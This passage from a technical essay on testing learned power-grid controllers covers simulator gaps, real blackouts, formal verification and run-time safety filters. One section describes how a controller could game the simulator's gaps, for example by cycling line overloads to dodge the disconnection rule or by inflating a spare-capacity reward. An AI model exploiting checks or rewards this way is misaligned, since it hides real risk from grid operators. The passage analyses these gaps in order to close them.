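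A limited number of EMT runs can correct a surrogate's estimate. Suppose the surrogate predicts overloads in 0.30% of a million random faults. The tester repeats 10,000 of these, chosen at random, in an EMT simulator and finds 12 overloads that the surrogate missed and 7 false alarms. The net difference is 5 in 10,000, so the corrected estimate is 0.35%. *Learned Control Variates for Rare Grid-Outage Estimation at Electric Vehicle Charging Stations* (2026) points out that a correction of this general kind keeps the estimate unbiased however poor the learned model is. But because the disagreements are also rare, with only 19 in this example, the corrected estimate has an error of about 12%, compared with 17% from the 10,000 EMT runs alone. Either way, the EMT runs would take about 35 days on one machine.

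### Failure rates under an opponent

An opponent changes how often outages happen, so a controller's failure rate in a test with attacks differs from its failure rate on a real grid. Suppose each attack has a 3% chance of causing a blackout. With seven attacks a week, as in the 2020 contest, the controller fails in about 19% of weeks. If the ten attacked lines have a total of one unplanned outage a year on a real grid, and those outages resemble the attacks, the controller fails about once in 33 years.

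However, real outages may not resemble the attacks. Storms disconnect several lines at once, and hot weather makes line failures more likely at times when demand is also high. Salako and Zhao explain that tests support a direct estimate of reliability only if each case is as likely in testing as in real operation.

Testers could in principle use importance sampling to estimate the real failure rate from runs against an opponent. They would need to know how likely each outage is in reality and how likely the opponent was to choose it. The opponent would also need some chance of causing every outage that can occur. The contest opponent could attack only ten of the grid's 59 lines, and Pan and colleagues excluded lines whose loss caused an immediate blackout, so weighting the results can't account for the outages left out.

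Researchers who test self-driving cars face a similar problem. They make dangerous traffic situations more frequent in simulation and then reweight the results. Jia and colleagues note that the results reflect real safety only if the assumed probabilities of real traffic behaviour are accurate.

The probability of each deliberate attack depends on the defence, because an attacker can study the grid before choosing a target and can choose a different one if the operator strengthens the first. Testers can report how often a controller fails when an attacker with certain abilities strikes, but they cannot turn this into a yearly blackout rate without guessing how often such attacks will happen.

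Each kind of test therefore supports a different claim:

| Test | Claim it can support |
|---|---|
| Random scenarios at realistic rates | An upper limit on the failure rate in that simulator |
| Importance sampling | An estimate of a rare failure rate, if the real probabilities are known and the sampling covers every dangerous case |
| Opponent with a fixed rule | A comparison of controllers under the same attacks |
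| Learned opponent | The existence of particular failures |
| Search for the most likely failure | A lower limit on the failure rate |

The lower limit comes from methods such as the adaptive stress testing of Lee and colleagues, which calculate the probability of each failure they find. If a storm sequence with a probability of 0.005% per week causes a blackout, the controller's weekly failure rate must be at least 0.005%. Combined with 3,000 randomly simulated weeks without a blackout, this would place the rate between 0.005% and 0.1%, provided that the simulator and its outage probabilities are accurate.

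### What retraining does to earlier results

Retraining changes a controller's network weights, and the new version has its own unknown failure rate. If the old version completed 2,000 runs and the new one completes 1,000, the operator cannot count all 3,000 as evidence about the new version. Its own 1,000 runs rule out only failure rates above 0.3%. For the same reason, when a nuclear protection system fails during testing, engineers fix it and start a new sequence of tests, as Salako and Zhao describe.

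The old results may still have some value. Salako and Zhao cite methods that carry over part of the confidence in an old system if there is good evidence that its replacement is no worse. Such evidence is hard to get for a neural network, because training on one kind of situation can change its decisions in others. Lee and colleagues' method runs two systems side by side and can be used to search for cases where the new version fails and the old one does not. One such case shows that the new version is worse in that situation, though it may still fail less often overall.

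Operators also need to know which results to replace. *An Approach to Maintaining Safety Case Evidence After A System Change* (2014) proposes recording the version of every input alongside each piece of evidence, so that software can find results based on an old version. *Assurance Case Development for Evolving Software Product Lines* (2025) describes a way to check whether old evidence still supports a claim after the system changes. Retraining a grid controller invalidates its earlier clean runs, but not the outage statistics or a surrogate's fit to EMT runs of the grid alone. A new power line could affect all three.

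Frequent retraining also makes it more likely that some version will pass by luck. Suppose developers train 20 versions, each with a true failure rate of 0.1%. Each has about a 5% chance of completing 3,000 runs without a failure, so the chance that at least one does is 64%. If the developers report only that version, its clean record is weak evidence that its failure rate is below 0.1%. They can avoid this problem by choosing one version before testing it on new scenarios, and by reporting every earlier version that failed.

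## What grid simulators leave out

A controller that completes 3,000 simulated weeks without a blackout probably fails in fewer than 0.1% of such weeks. But a real grid can also fail in ways that the simulator does not contain, so the real failure rate has two parts:

$$p_{\text{real}}\ \le\ p_{\text{simulated kinds}}+p_{\text{omitted kinds}}$$

If the kinds of failure a simulator omits cause a blackout once every two years, they do so in about 1% of weeks. Running 3,000 simulated weeks without a failure puts an upper limit of 0.1% on the weekly rate of failures the simulator does include, so the real rate could be as high as 1.1%. Running 100 times as many weeks without a failure lowers the 0.1% limit to 0.001%, but the real rate is still about 1%, because the extra runs don't test for the omitted kinds.

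### What Grid2Op contains

Besides the thermal limits, maintenance, line outages and waiting periods described earlier, Grid2Op models AC power flows and limits how fast power plants can change their output. Marchesini and colleagues list what environments of this kind still need before anyone could use the resulting controllers on a real grid:

| Feature | In the current benchmark | What more realism requires |
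|---|---|---|
| Size | Up to 118 substations | Hundreds to thousands of connection points |
| Demand and generation | Synthetic data | Real data, or more realistic synthetic data |
| Overloads | A line disconnects after a set time | Realistic costs, because operators try to prevent overheating at all costs |
| Substations | Any element can connect to either busbar | Only the connections that the real equipment allows |
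| Phase-shifting transformers, which steer power between lines | Simplified settings | A more accurate model of their effect |
| Maintenance | One kind | Separate treatment of on-site and remote work |
| Batteries | The controller charges and discharges them | Clarity on how much control operators have over them |

A researcher could fix most of these within Grid2Op. Other omissions are harder to fix because they come from the type of simulation or from missing information.

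The clearest omission is fast behaviour. During the Iberian blackout of April 2025, more than 2.5 gigawatts of generation disconnected in about 78 seconds, according to Power Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout*, a summary of the official report. This would fit between two of Grid2Op's five-minute steps. Half an hour earlier, power had oscillated at 0.63 cycles per second, or about 190 swings per step. Even detailed simulators omit some fast behaviour. Jia and colleagues explain that models of whole grids usually ignore the individual switching operations inside inverters, because filters smooth out their effect.

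Grid2Op disconnects overloaded lines but does not model the protective relays in power plants, which disconnect equipment when a voltage, current or frequency goes outside a set range. Each relay has a threshold and a delay, and many measure the voltage inside the plant, which can differ from the voltage operators monitor on the transmission grid.

In Grid2Op's standard set-up, measurements are also accurate and up to date, and actions take effect at once. On a real grid, readings arrive late and commands take time to carry out. Control-room software typically reassesses the grid every five or ten minutes, or when an event triggers it. Operators who switch equipment quickly can change the grid again before the software has reassessed it, according to the Electric Power Research Institute's *Review of the Iberian Peninsula incident investigation* (2026), which the power companies Iberdrola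 and Endesa sponsored.

People and markets react to events, but Grid2Op mostly replays demand and generation from prepared files. In Spain, many plants change their output when a new trading hour begins, and EPRI reports that these changes have contributed to oscillations.

Operators also do not know every setting of the equipment on their grid, so people who build simulators have to guess some of them. A guess can matter a great deal, as it did with the random disturbance Almada and colleagues assumed in their earlier study. Official risk studies have similar problems. Ofgem's *Frequency Risk and Control Report 2025*, an independent review published by the British energy regulator, examined a proposal to run the grid with less inertia, the rotating mass in generators that slows changes in frequency. It found that the study supporting the proposal used a simplified frequency model that lacked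 detailed validation and might overlook local effects on protection and small generators.

A simulator can test a controller only under the conditions its scenario generator produces. Grid2Op's synthetic demand and generation data represent what Marchesini and colleagues call "ideal conditions". If the generator never produces an unusually sunny day with very low demand, more runs won't show how the controller would handle one.

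### How a controller can exploit the gaps

Simplified physics can create loopholes for a controller, just as the opponent's cancellation rule did for Krame Kadurha and colleagues.

Grid2Op disconnects a line that stays above its limit for more than two steps in a row. A controller could keep a line at 130% of its limit for two steps, reduce it to 95% for one, and repeat this all day without triggering a disconnection, though the waiting periods might force it to switch different substations in turn. Over each three-step cycle of 15 minutes, the line would produce an average of (1.3² + 1.3² + 0.95²)/3 = 1.43 times as much heat as at its limit. On a real grid, the line could sag into a tree, but the simulator would record no problem.

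A controller could also depend on a substation arrangement that the real switches do not allow, or wear out equipment by switching it too often. Topology actions cost almost nothing in the simulator, but Marchesini and colleagues note that engineers disagree about how often real components can switch without damage. The successful controllers in their tests tended to rearrange the grid actively.

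The reward can encourage the wrong actions. Under the spare-capacity reward that van der Sar and colleagues describe, a line at 20% of its limit earns 1 − 0.2² = 0.96 out of 1. A controller can therefore increase its reward by reconnecting every available line, because this spreads the power more thinly. However, lightly loaded lines were one of the causes of the blackout in Spain.

### The Iberian blackout

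This blackout and the other events below show what conventional models and studies missed. No official finding attributes any of them to a learned controller.

A lightly loaded line can raise the voltage because it both absorbs and produces reactive power. If *I* is the current, *V* the voltage, and *X* and *B* are constants of the line, the reactive power it absorbs is roughly

$$Q_{\text{line}}\approx XI^2-BV^2$$

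Suppose a fully loaded line absorbs 160 megavars (MVAr, the unit of reactive power) through its inductance and produces 100 through its capacitance, so it absorbs 60 overall. At a quarter of that current, the inductance absorbs only 10 MVAr, because its absorption varies with the square of the current. The line then supplies a net 90 MVAr, which raises the voltage.

ENTSO-E's *Expert Panel Final Report 28 April 2025 Blackout in Spain and Portugal* (2026) describes how operators in Spain and France responded to two periods of oscillation that day by reducing exports and reconnecting lines. These actions damped the oscillations but also reduced the load on the lines and raised the voltage, though it stayed within the operating range.

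Shortly after 12:32, large renewable plants cut their output by about 500 MW. They ran at a fixed power factor, so they absorbed reactive power in a fixed ratio to their output. Albustami and Taha (2025) calculate in *The Iberian Blackout* that this ratio is 0.203 at a power factor of 0.98, so the cut removed about 100 MVAr of absorption just as the voltage was rising.

At 12:32:57, overvoltage protection disconnected a transformer near Granada. The grid lost 355 MW of generation and 165 MVAr of reactive power absorption, so the voltage rose further at other plants. Nineteen seconds later, 727 MW disconnected near Badajoz, then another 928 MW within about two seconds. By 12:33:21, Spain had lost its alternating-current links to France and Morocco.

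Just before the Granada transformer disconnected, the voltage on its 400-kilovolt side was 417.9 kilovolts, below the 420-kilovolt limit that most of Europe uses. According to EPRI, fast voltage changes at 400 kilovolts caused overvoltages on the 220-kilovolt side, where many renewable plants connect. A conventional N-1 check would have had difficulty predicting the disconnection, because it models the grid only after it has settled and leaves out the overvoltage relays inside plants.

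ENTSO-E blames the blackout on a combination of weak voltage control, relay settings unsuited to the grid, shunt reactors (which lower voltage by absorbing reactive power) that operators had to switch by hand, and too small a gap between permitted voltages and those at which plants disconnect. The investigation did not identify a faulty simulation model as a main cause. EPRI adds that public reports had not documented which analysis tools the Spanish control room had or how they performed, so it is unclear whether operators had a tool that could have warned them.

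The design of the automatic defences also rested on the false assumption that a shortage of power would be the only problem. They disconnect customers when the frequency falls, because a sudden loss of generation normally leaves too little power. They worked as designed in Spain and Portugal, but disconnecting customers also reduces the load on lines, which EPRI warns can make an overvoltage worse.

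In simulations run after the blackout, the investigators found that larger reserves of reactive power could have prevented the cascade, but that more inertia would not have kept Spain's grid synchronized with the rest of Europe's. By then they knew which plants had disconnected and when, which a team testing a controller before the blackout would have had to guess.

### Solar plants in Texas and elsewhere

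Official reviews in the United States blame poor models. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which sets reliability standards for the grid, has studied a series of events in which a fault on a line or transformer caused distant solar and wind plants to cut their output. Two of the best known, near Odessa, Texas, in 2021 and 2022, each involved the sudden loss of more than 1,000 MW of solar power.

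The plants' inverters have protective software that can stop or reduce their output within a fraction of a second. In its 2023 alert *Inverter-Based Resource Performance Issues*, issued after the Odessa events, NERC asked plant owners to work with manufacturers on the protection settings.

NERC's *Inverter Based Resource Modeling Deficiencies Aggregated Report* covers ten large disturbances since 2016, with a total loss of nearly 15,000 MW, about 10,000 MW of it between 2020 and 2024. It lists poor modelling and poor study practices among the contributing causes.

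In *Inverter-Based Resource Performance and Modeling* (May 2025), NERC told grid companies and plant owners to improve their technical requirements and studies. It stated that current planning processes had failed to predict these major events and that its own studies could not reproduce them. The failure to reproduce them is more worrying for anyone who relies on simulation, because investigators normally know far more about an event than planners did beforehand.

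A similar problem can undermine an N-1 check. In the Czech Republic on 4 July 2025, a broken wire disconnected a 400-kilovolt line, and generation in one part of the grid then dropped unexpectedly. ENTSO-E's *4 July 2025 grid incident in the Czech Republic* (2026) concludes that this drop led to growing overloads within a couple of minutes. A calculation that removes the line but leaves every power plant at its planned output tests an easier situation than the one that occurred.

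### Data centres in Virginia

On 10 July 2024, about 1,500 MW of data centre demand disappeared from the grid in Northern Virginia. NERC's *Incident Review Considering Simultaneous Voltage-Sensitive Load Reductions*, published in January 2025, traces the loss to two automatic systems that each worked as intended.

A device on a 230-kilovolt line had failed and caused a short circuit. Protection disconnected the line within 42 milliseconds. Many faults are temporary, so the line's controls then tried to reconnect it, three times from each end. This caused six short circuits in 82 seconds, each of which briefly reduced nearby voltage to 25–40% of normal.

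Data centres switch to batteries when the voltage drops, and many return to the grid as soon as it recovers. But some also count the drops. Typically, after three in a minute, the data centre moves to its backup supply and stays there until someone reconnects it by hand. The third drop came 16 seconds after the first, and about 1,260 MW of demand left the grid at that moment and stayed off for hours.

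Operators had long planned for the sudden loss of large power plants, but not for the loss of so much demand at once. Voltage rose to 7% above its nominal value, and they had to switch off capacitors to lower it. The loads' behaviour was missing from planning altogether, rather than modelled inaccurately, and NERC recommended that grid companies require models of how large loads respond to faults.

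This case shows why more runs may not help. A standard test applies one short circuit to each line and then clears it. A tester could simulate a million of these without triggering a rule that requires three voltage drops in a minute. To find the failure, the simulator must model the repeated reconnection attempts, the data centres' counters and the time window together.

Knowing about the first event did not prevent larger ones. PJM, which runs the grid in Virginia and much of the eastern United States, reported a similar loss of about 1,500 MW in February 2025 and one of about 3,800 MW on 22 July 2026. In the 2026 event, a mechanical failure disabled a single 230-kilovolt line, and 2,970 MW of data centre demand disconnected from the grid. The resulting rise in voltage drove a second group of data centres onto their backup supplies. A model that included only the counting rule from 2024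 would not have predicted this second loss.

In May 2026, before the largest event, NERC's *Computational Load Modeling, Studies, Instrumentation, Commissioning, Operations, Protection, and Control* (2026) ordered grid companies to address the risks from such loads. Replies to a 2025 alert had shown that the companies generally lacked adequate processes for doing so, according to EEPower's *NERC Warns AI Data Centers Threaten Grid Reliability*.

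### Adding the missing equipment

One remedy is to add the missing equipment to the model, as Albustami and Taha did for overvoltage relays. For each possible event, their method calculates the voltage at every relay during the short period that determines whether the relay disconnects. If a relay would disconnect, the method updates the simulated grid and checks whether the change would trigger other relays. It then searches for a fast change in reactive power that would stop the cascade.

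The method was tested on four standard grids and on a 2,000-bus grid, where the tests reproduced the mechanism of the Iberian blackout. It identified every event that led to further disconnections within the relays' time window, and no plant it declared safe disconnected in that window. When data on a relay are missing, it can report that there is not enough information to reach a conclusion.

The researchers checked these results against more detailed simulations, so an error common to both would remain hidden. The method also covers only overvoltage cascades, not the thermal overloads that controllers trained in Grid2Op mainly learn to prevent. A controller's developers would need models of both.

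### Varying the simulator's parameters

Where nobody knows the right value of a parameter, developers can train the controller on many values. At the start of each episode, the program draws a new set of parameters ξ from a distribution *P*, and training looks for the policy that does best on average:

$$\max_\pi\ \mathbb{E}_{\xi\sim P}\Big[\sum_t R_t\,\Big|\,\pi,\xi\Big]$$

Domain randomisation, which roboticists use to prepare controllers for real machines, varies a simulator's parameters between training episodes. On a grid, these parameters could be line limits, relay thresholds or delays. Suppose a solar plant in the simulator always disconnects at 1.10 times the nominal voltage. A controller can learn to run the plant at 1.09. If the threshold instead varies evenly between 1.05 and 1.15, the plant disconnects in 40% of episodes at 1.09 but in only 10% at 1.06, so the controller learns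 to leave a larger margin.

Choosing the range of simulator parameters for training takes judgement, because too narrow a range can exclude the true value and too wide a range may make the controller so cautious that it wastes capacity. Training maximises an average, so rare but disastrous combinations of parameters have little influence on the controller. An adversary that chooses the parameters could find such combinations more often, much as the adversaries trained by Pinto and colleagues did for simulated robots.

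Drawing each parameter separately can also be misleading. Suppose each of ten plants has a 10% chance of a setting that disconnects it too early. If the settings are independent, the chance that all ten have the fault is one in ten billion. If all ten use the same manufacturer's default, it is 10%. This is a realistic concern. Power Magazine reports that the Iberian investigators found several conventional generators that appeared to use manufacturers' default settings for voltage support.

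Varying a simulator's parameters also cannot add a mechanism that the simulator lacks. In the Virginia case, a tester could have tried every voltage threshold for the data centres and still missed the rule that counts voltage drops.

### Simulating communications as well

Co-simulation links a grid simulator to a simulator of the communication network. The grid simulator calculates voltages and power flows and passes them as measurements to the network simulator, which delays or loses some of them. The controller acts on the measurements that arrive, and its commands travel back through the same simulated network.

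Simulating delays can show when a good decision comes too late. In Spain, 19 seconds passed between the first large disconnection and the second. If measurements take 5 seconds to arrive, the controller takes 1 second to decide, and sending the command and operating the equipment take another 15, the action comes 2 seconds after the second disconnection. In Grid2Op, the same controller would appear to act immediately.

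Testers must choose how often the two simulators exchange data. If the exchange happens once a second, a 42-millisecond voltage drop like the first one in Virginia can begin and end between two exchanges. Shorter intervals slow the simulation. The communication model also has the same weakness as the grid model, since it contains only the delays and faults that its designers thought of.

### Testing with real equipment

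In a hardware-in-the-loop test, engineers connect a real device, such as a relay or an inverter's control unit, to a simulated grid. The simulator sends the device the electrical signals it would receive in the field, and the device's response changes the simulated grid. The device runs its actual software, so engineers can test it without knowing every rule in that software.

Engineers could have discovered the counting rule by connecting a data centre's power controls to such a simulator, but only if they had caused three voltage drops within a minute. The test replaces an uncertain model with a real device, but the tester still chooses the scenarios.

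A simulator connected to a physical device must compute each second of grid behavior in one second or less. Detailed electromagnetic transient (EMT) simulation of a large grid is usually much slower than that, so engineers typically simulate a small area in detail and simplify the rest. They can also test only a few devices at a time. A laboratory test of one inverter does not show how thousands will interact, or whether plants in the field use the same settings.

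### Updating the model from measurements

A digital twin is a model of a particular grid that engineers keep up to date with measurements. One way to update it is to choose the parameters θ that make the model's predictions *f* match the measurements *y* as closely as possible, given the conditions *u* at each time:

$$\hat\theta=\arg\min_\theta\ \sum_t\big(y_t-f_\theta(u_t)\big)^2$$

Fitting a simulator's parameters to operating data works well for parameters that affect everyday operation, such as the resistance of a line, but badly for those that matter only in an emergency. Suppose a solar plant disconnects at 1.08 times the nominal voltage, but the voltage has never exceeded 1.06. Every threshold above 1.06 then fits the data equally well, and years of normal operation would not reveal the true one.

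Small disturbances can provide some of the information that simulators lack. After the Iberian blackout, the investigators recommended that operators check every unexpected generator disconnection during normal operation, because these checks could reveal a wrong setting before it contributes to a blackout. They also recommended a standard way to save a common European grid model immediately after a major event, so that engineers can reproduce what happened.

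Grid operators receive no data from some equipment. In Spain, they could not monitor most rooftop solar systems below 1 MW, and investigators needed records from inverter manufacturers to link the disconnection of these systems to the rising voltage. A digital twin fitted to past events can also fail to predict the next one if equipment responds in a new way or much more of it has connected since, as the loss of data centre demand in 2026 showed.

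### Advising without acting

In shadow operation, the controller receives live measurements from a real grid and recommends actions, but human operators make all the decisions. This removes several simulator gaps, because the demand, weather, equipment, communication delays and market behaviour are real. A bad recommendation also does no direct harm.

When operators decline a controller's recommendation, nobody observes how following it would have affected the grid. Engineers have to simulate the recommended action, so their estimate of its effects is subject to the simulator's errors. For example, a power flow calculation can show that reconnecting a line would have reduced an overload, but not whether it would have started an oscillation or raised the voltage at a plant's relay.

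Shadow operation also tests the controller only in situations that human operators create. If they keep most substations in their usual arrangement, a year of shadow operation provides almost no evidence about the unusual arrangements the controller would have produced after a few days of controlling the grid. Most of the failures Lehna and colleagues recorded under learned controllers came after substations had been switched out of their usual arrangement.

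Emergencies are also rare. Even if every week counted as an independent test and engineers could recognise every dangerous recommendation, a year without a dangerous recommendation would rule out only rates above about 5.6% per week. Operators can learn more from the trial by recording why they reject a recommendation. For instance, if they reject one because a substation lacks the necessary switch, they have found an error in the simulator that engineers can correct before the next round of training.

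## Formal proofs and run-time safeguards

Operators can rely less on sampled tests if they can prove that a controller behaves correctly for every input in a defined set, or if they check each of its decisions before carrying it out. Both approaches depend on a model of the grid, although some simple safeguards work without one.

### Bounding a network's output

A neuron multiplies each input by a weight, adds the results and a constant, and in the most common design replaces a negative total with zero. Suppose a neuron receives the loadings of two lines. The first, *x*₁, is between 0.7 and 0.9 of its limit, and the second, *x*₂, is between 0.4 and 0.6. The neuron calculates

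$$z=2x_1-x_2-1\qquad\qquad a=\max(0,z)$$

The smallest possible *z* is 1.4 − 0.6 − 1 = −0.2, and the largest is 1.8 − 0.4 − 1 = 0.4. The output *a* is therefore between 0 and 0.4. If the controller switches a line only when *a* exceeds 0.5, it will not switch the line for any loadings in these ranges. A verifier, a program that proves such statements, computes the ranges for each layer of the network from those of the layer before.

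The ranges can become too wide. If the next layer subtracts one copy of this neuron from another, the true result is always zero, but simple interval arithmetic treats the copies as independent and gives a range from −0.4 to 0.4. Better verifiers track how each value depends on the inputs and split the problem into cases. Here, both copies are zero when *z* is negative and equal *z* when it is positive, so they cancel out in either case.

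Each split can double the number of cases, so 400 neurons could in principle require 2⁴⁰⁰ cases. Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini (2026), in *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies*, note that the exact problem is NP-hard, which means no known method is fast in every case. A verifier may therefore find a proof, find an input that breaks the rule, or run out of time.

### The first proofs for power systems

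Venzke and Chatzivasileiadis (2019), in *Verification of Neural Network Behaviour*, applied this kind of verification to networks that label operating points as safe or unsafe under the N-1 rule. These networks screen operating points and do not control the grid. For a point *x*ʳᵉᶠ that the network labels safe, the researchers solved

$$\min_x\ \big(y_{\text{safe}}(x)-y_{\text{unsafe}}(x)\big)\qquad\text{subject to}\qquad |x_i-x_i^{\text{ref}}|\le\varepsilon\ \text{ for every input } i$$

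Here each *y* is the network's score for a label. If the minimum is above zero, every point within ε of the original gets the same label. They gave each neuron an on/off variable so that a standard optimisation program could find the exact minimum.

A test on a 9-node grid started with all generation and demand at their lowest values and calculated how far the inputs could move before some combination changed a network's label from safe to unsafe. For one network, this distance was 32.7% of the inputs' full range, but the grid model put the true limit at about 31.7%. The proof correctly showed that the network labels the whole region safe, but the outer edge of that region is unsafe because the network had learned the boundary slightly wrong.

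The set of inputs also has to be realistic. When the researchers computed the highest wind output that the network would classify as safe, they got 97% to 99% of the wind farm's capacity, but the true limit was 92.5%. The optimisation had produced impossible cases, with high wind output and no demand to use it. After they required generation to match demand, the computed maximums fell to about 90%. *GPU-Accelerated Verification of Machine Learning Models for Power Systems* (2023) later built such requirements into faster verifiers.

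Failed proofs were useful too. Venzke and Chatzivasileiadis collected 1,152 inputs that the 9-node network mislabelled and added them to its training data. Its accuracy on separate test data rose from 97.8% to 99.5%.

Computing time was already a problem on a 162-node grid, where a check of a neural network with four layers of 100 neurons produced no answer within 50 minutes. After the researchers removed 80% of the network's connections and retrained it, the same check took 22 seconds.

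### How large a network can be

Later studies have used larger grids. In *Neural Networks for AC Optimal Power Flow*, Giraud, Nellikkath and colleagues (2025) verified networks that predict the voltage at every node when power plants meet demand at the lowest cost. They trained some networks in the usual way and others with a penalty based on the verifier's bounds. The table shows how far voltages could go outside their limits, as a fraction of nominal voltage.

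| Nodes | Neurons in each of three layers | Proven limit, usual training | Proven limit, with penalty | Worst of 5,000 tests, with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 57 | 100 | 3.44 | 0.13 | 0.00 |
| 118 | 100 | 1.32 | 0.38 | 0.02 |
| 300 | 150 | 2.73 | 0.37 | 0.08 |
| 793 | 250 | 53.0 | 0.35 | 0.05 |

The verifier ran out of time before it could prove a bound tighter than 53, so the figure does not mean that the network would predict 53 times the nominal voltage. For the 793-node network trained with the penalty, the true worst case is between the violation of 0.05 found in testing and the proven upper bound of 0.35. A violation of 0.35 would be severe, because it would put the voltage at 1.40 when the upper limit is 1.05. Giraud and colleagues acknowledge that this bound may need to be lower before operators could use such networks widely.

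The proofs cover every combination of demands between 60% and 100% of nominal, on a grid with fixed connections. They do not apply when demand falls to 50%, or after a topology action changes the connections. They also cover only a single prediction, whereas a controller makes a long series of decisions that affect one another.

Proofs about such series involve much smaller networks than proofs about single predictions. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, list the problems set for the competing verifiers. The power system networks had up to 680,000 parameters and 402 inputs, but each check concerned one prediction. In the problem of proving that a controller keeps a simulated drone stable, the network had 275 parameters and 6 inputs. Competitors and other researchers proposed these problems, and their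 sizes are not hard limits on what can be proved, but a controller for the 118-substation grid needs 186 inputs for the line loadings alone.

### Proofs about behaviour over time

A controller can choose an acceptable action at every step and still cause a failure, because small errors add up. A proof about its behaviour over time has to include the grid's response. If *x*ₜ is the state of the grid, π the controller's policy, *w*ₜ a disturbance and *f* the model that gives the next state, the claim is

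$$x_{t+1}=f\big(x_t,\pi(x_t),w_t\big),\qquad x_t\in S\ \text{ for all } t,\ \text{ all } x_0\in X_0\ \text{ and all } w_t\in W$$

The proof holds only for the starting states in *X*₀, and it rests on three further assumptions:

- **The grid model *f*.** If it omits the relays in solar plants, the proof does not cover failures that those relays cause.
- **The set of disturbances *W*.** If it contains only single outages, the controller may fail when a storm disconnects two lines.
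- **The specification *S*, which defines acceptable states.** If it says only that no line may be overloaded, a blackout satisfies it, because no current flows.

One way to prove stability is to find a Lyapunov function, a quantity that is zero at the desired state, positive everywhere else, and falls at every step. Suppose *x* is the deviation of the grid's frequency from its target. Without control, the deviation grows by 10% per step, and the controller adds a correction *u*:

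$$x_{t+1}=1.1\,x_t+u_t\qquad\qquad V(x)=x^2$$

Suppose also that the network's correction always opposes the deviation and is between 0.3 and 0.9 times its size. The next deviation is then between 0.2 and 0.8 times the current one, so *V* falls to at most 64% of its previous value, and the frequency returns to its target. The proof requires only the range of the correction. But if the real deviation grows by 40% per step without correction, the next one can be 1.4 − 0.3 = 1.1 times as large, and *V* can rise.

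*Stability-Constrained Imitation Learning for Performance-Guaranteed Neural Feedback Frequency Control in Microgrids* (2026) uses this approach for small grids. It separates the network's weights from its nonlinear parts and bounds the latter, much like the range for *u* above. The network must satisfy the resulting stability condition as it learns to imitate another controller. Developers can also train a controller and check the condition afterwards. *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (2026) shows how to do this with the verifier that won the 2025 competition.

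Such methods suit frequency or voltage control better than topology control. Every topology action changes the grid's equations, so a proof for one arrangement may not hold for the next. *Closing the Loop* (2022) adds that controllers designed around Lyapunov conditions can perform worse than others, and that these methods may not give guarantees against every contingency.

### Checking each action before it happens

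A run-time safeguard does not require a proof about the neural network. It could work as follows:

1. The learned controller ranks its preferred actions.
2. A filter removes those that the equipment cannot carry out or that would exceed a limit on switching.
3. The filter simulates the remaining actions, including the loss of each important component afterwards.
4. It passes on the highest-ranked action that keeps every line within its limits. If none does, a conventional controller takes over.
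5. If there is time, an operator approves or rejects the action.

In the earlier example, splitting a substation reduced the flow on line A from 120 to 80 MW but left a generator connected only through that line. A filter that checks only the resulting flows would approve the split, but one that also simulates the loss of line A would detect that the generator would be cut off.

When the conventional controller takes over as the fallback, it has to start from whatever state the learned controller left. If the learned controller has rearranged six substations and the fallback returns one to normal per five-minute step, restoring them all takes at least half an hour, and some of the intermediate arrangements may cause overloads.

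Human approval works best in planning, where operators have time to compare options. It is less useful when a line will trip in ten minutes, and useless against a cascade that takes seconds. Operators also need a way to judge a recommendation. In *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Policies for Power Grid Operations*, Marzari, Leofante and Marchesini (2025) propose "what-if" explanations. Such an explanation could tell an operator that the controller would have left a substation alone if one line had been at 90% of its limit instead of 97%.

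### The return of online simulation

Omnes and colleagues proposed training controllers in advance to reduce simulation during operation. But many successful controllers still simulate their options before acting, including the top ten in each track of the 2020 contest and the 2026 controller from Krame Kadurha and colleagues.

The AlphaZero-style controller from Zetto and colleagues starts searching when a line reaches 98% of its limit and runs up to 250 simulations per decision. A version whose search had no guidance from a learned policy or value estimate survived an average of 7,220 of 8,064 steps, compared with 7,250 for the version with the original guidance. The researchers suggest that the "intelligence" in grid control may lie more in the search and in physics-based rules than in the learned policy.

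With the solver speeds given earlier, simulating 250 actions once each on the 186-line grid takes less than a tenth of a second on one core, and checking every single-line outage after each action takes about 12 seconds. On the 2,869-node grid, with 3,804 outages per action, the same check takes about two minutes on 80 cores. If a learned controller first cuts the list to ten actions, that falls to five seconds, so learning still saves time even though it does not replace the simulation.

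These figures cover only steady states. Checking the dynamics of 250 actions against the 239 single outages that Gràcia-Calvo and colleagues studied would mean about 60,000 cases. A similar number took them five hours on 384 cores, so a filter cannot do this within minutes.

### Operators' rules and learned constraints

Some useful safeguards need little computation. Marchesini and colleagues tested two rules based on operators' practice and earlier competition entries. Under the first, the controller does nothing while every line is below 95% of its limit. Under the second, it uses these periods to return substations to their usual arrangement, one at a time. The table shows the average share of a month that controllers trained with PPO survived.

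| Grid | No rule | Waits below 95% | Restores substations below 95% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 substations | 74% | 99% | 97% |
| 36 substations, with opponent | 6% | 17% | 29% |
| 118 substations, no opponent | 7% | 13% | 18% |
| 118 substations, with opponent | 4% | 18% | 28% |

Across three algorithms and these four grids, the rules improved survival in 23 of 24 comparisons. All controllers had the same 48-hour training limit, and those with rules completed fewer training steps in that time, so longer training cannot explain the improvement. A likely reason is that the network only has to learn what to do when the grid is under stress. The rules do not guarantee survival, though, and no controller on the larger grids lasted a third of the month.

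Another option is to teach the controller the limits during training. The benchmark includes 64 tasks that do this, each with one of two constraints. The first forbids unmet demand and any splitting of the grid into separate parts. The second limits how often lines may be overloaded, or disconnected because of an overload. The usual training method turns a constraint into an adjustable penalty:

$$\text{objective}=J-\lambda\,(C-\tau)$$

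*J* is the average reward, *C* is the average number of violations per episode, τ is the permitted number, and λ is a weight that rises while the controller breaks the constraint. Suppose τ is 5. A controller with no violations in 96 episodes and 100 violations in each of four others averages 4 per episode, so it satisfies the constraint even though four episodes went badly wrong. This method limits only the average, whereas a filter checks every action against its limit.

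In the benchmark, the constrained controllers ran even the 14-substation grid poorly and had worse overloads than the unconstrained ones. Marchesini and colleagues suspect that the constraints made it too hard for the controllers to learn anything useful.

Marzari, Leofante and Marchesini had more success on a grid with only six substations. They recorded situations in which the controller acted unsafely and started some later training episodes from them, reducing the share of such episodes to zero as training went on. Over 50 runs, the method produced higher rewards and fewer violations, with and without explicit constraints. They did not run a verifier during training because it would have taken too much computation and people have to write each safety rule by hand.

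### When the safeguard has the same false data

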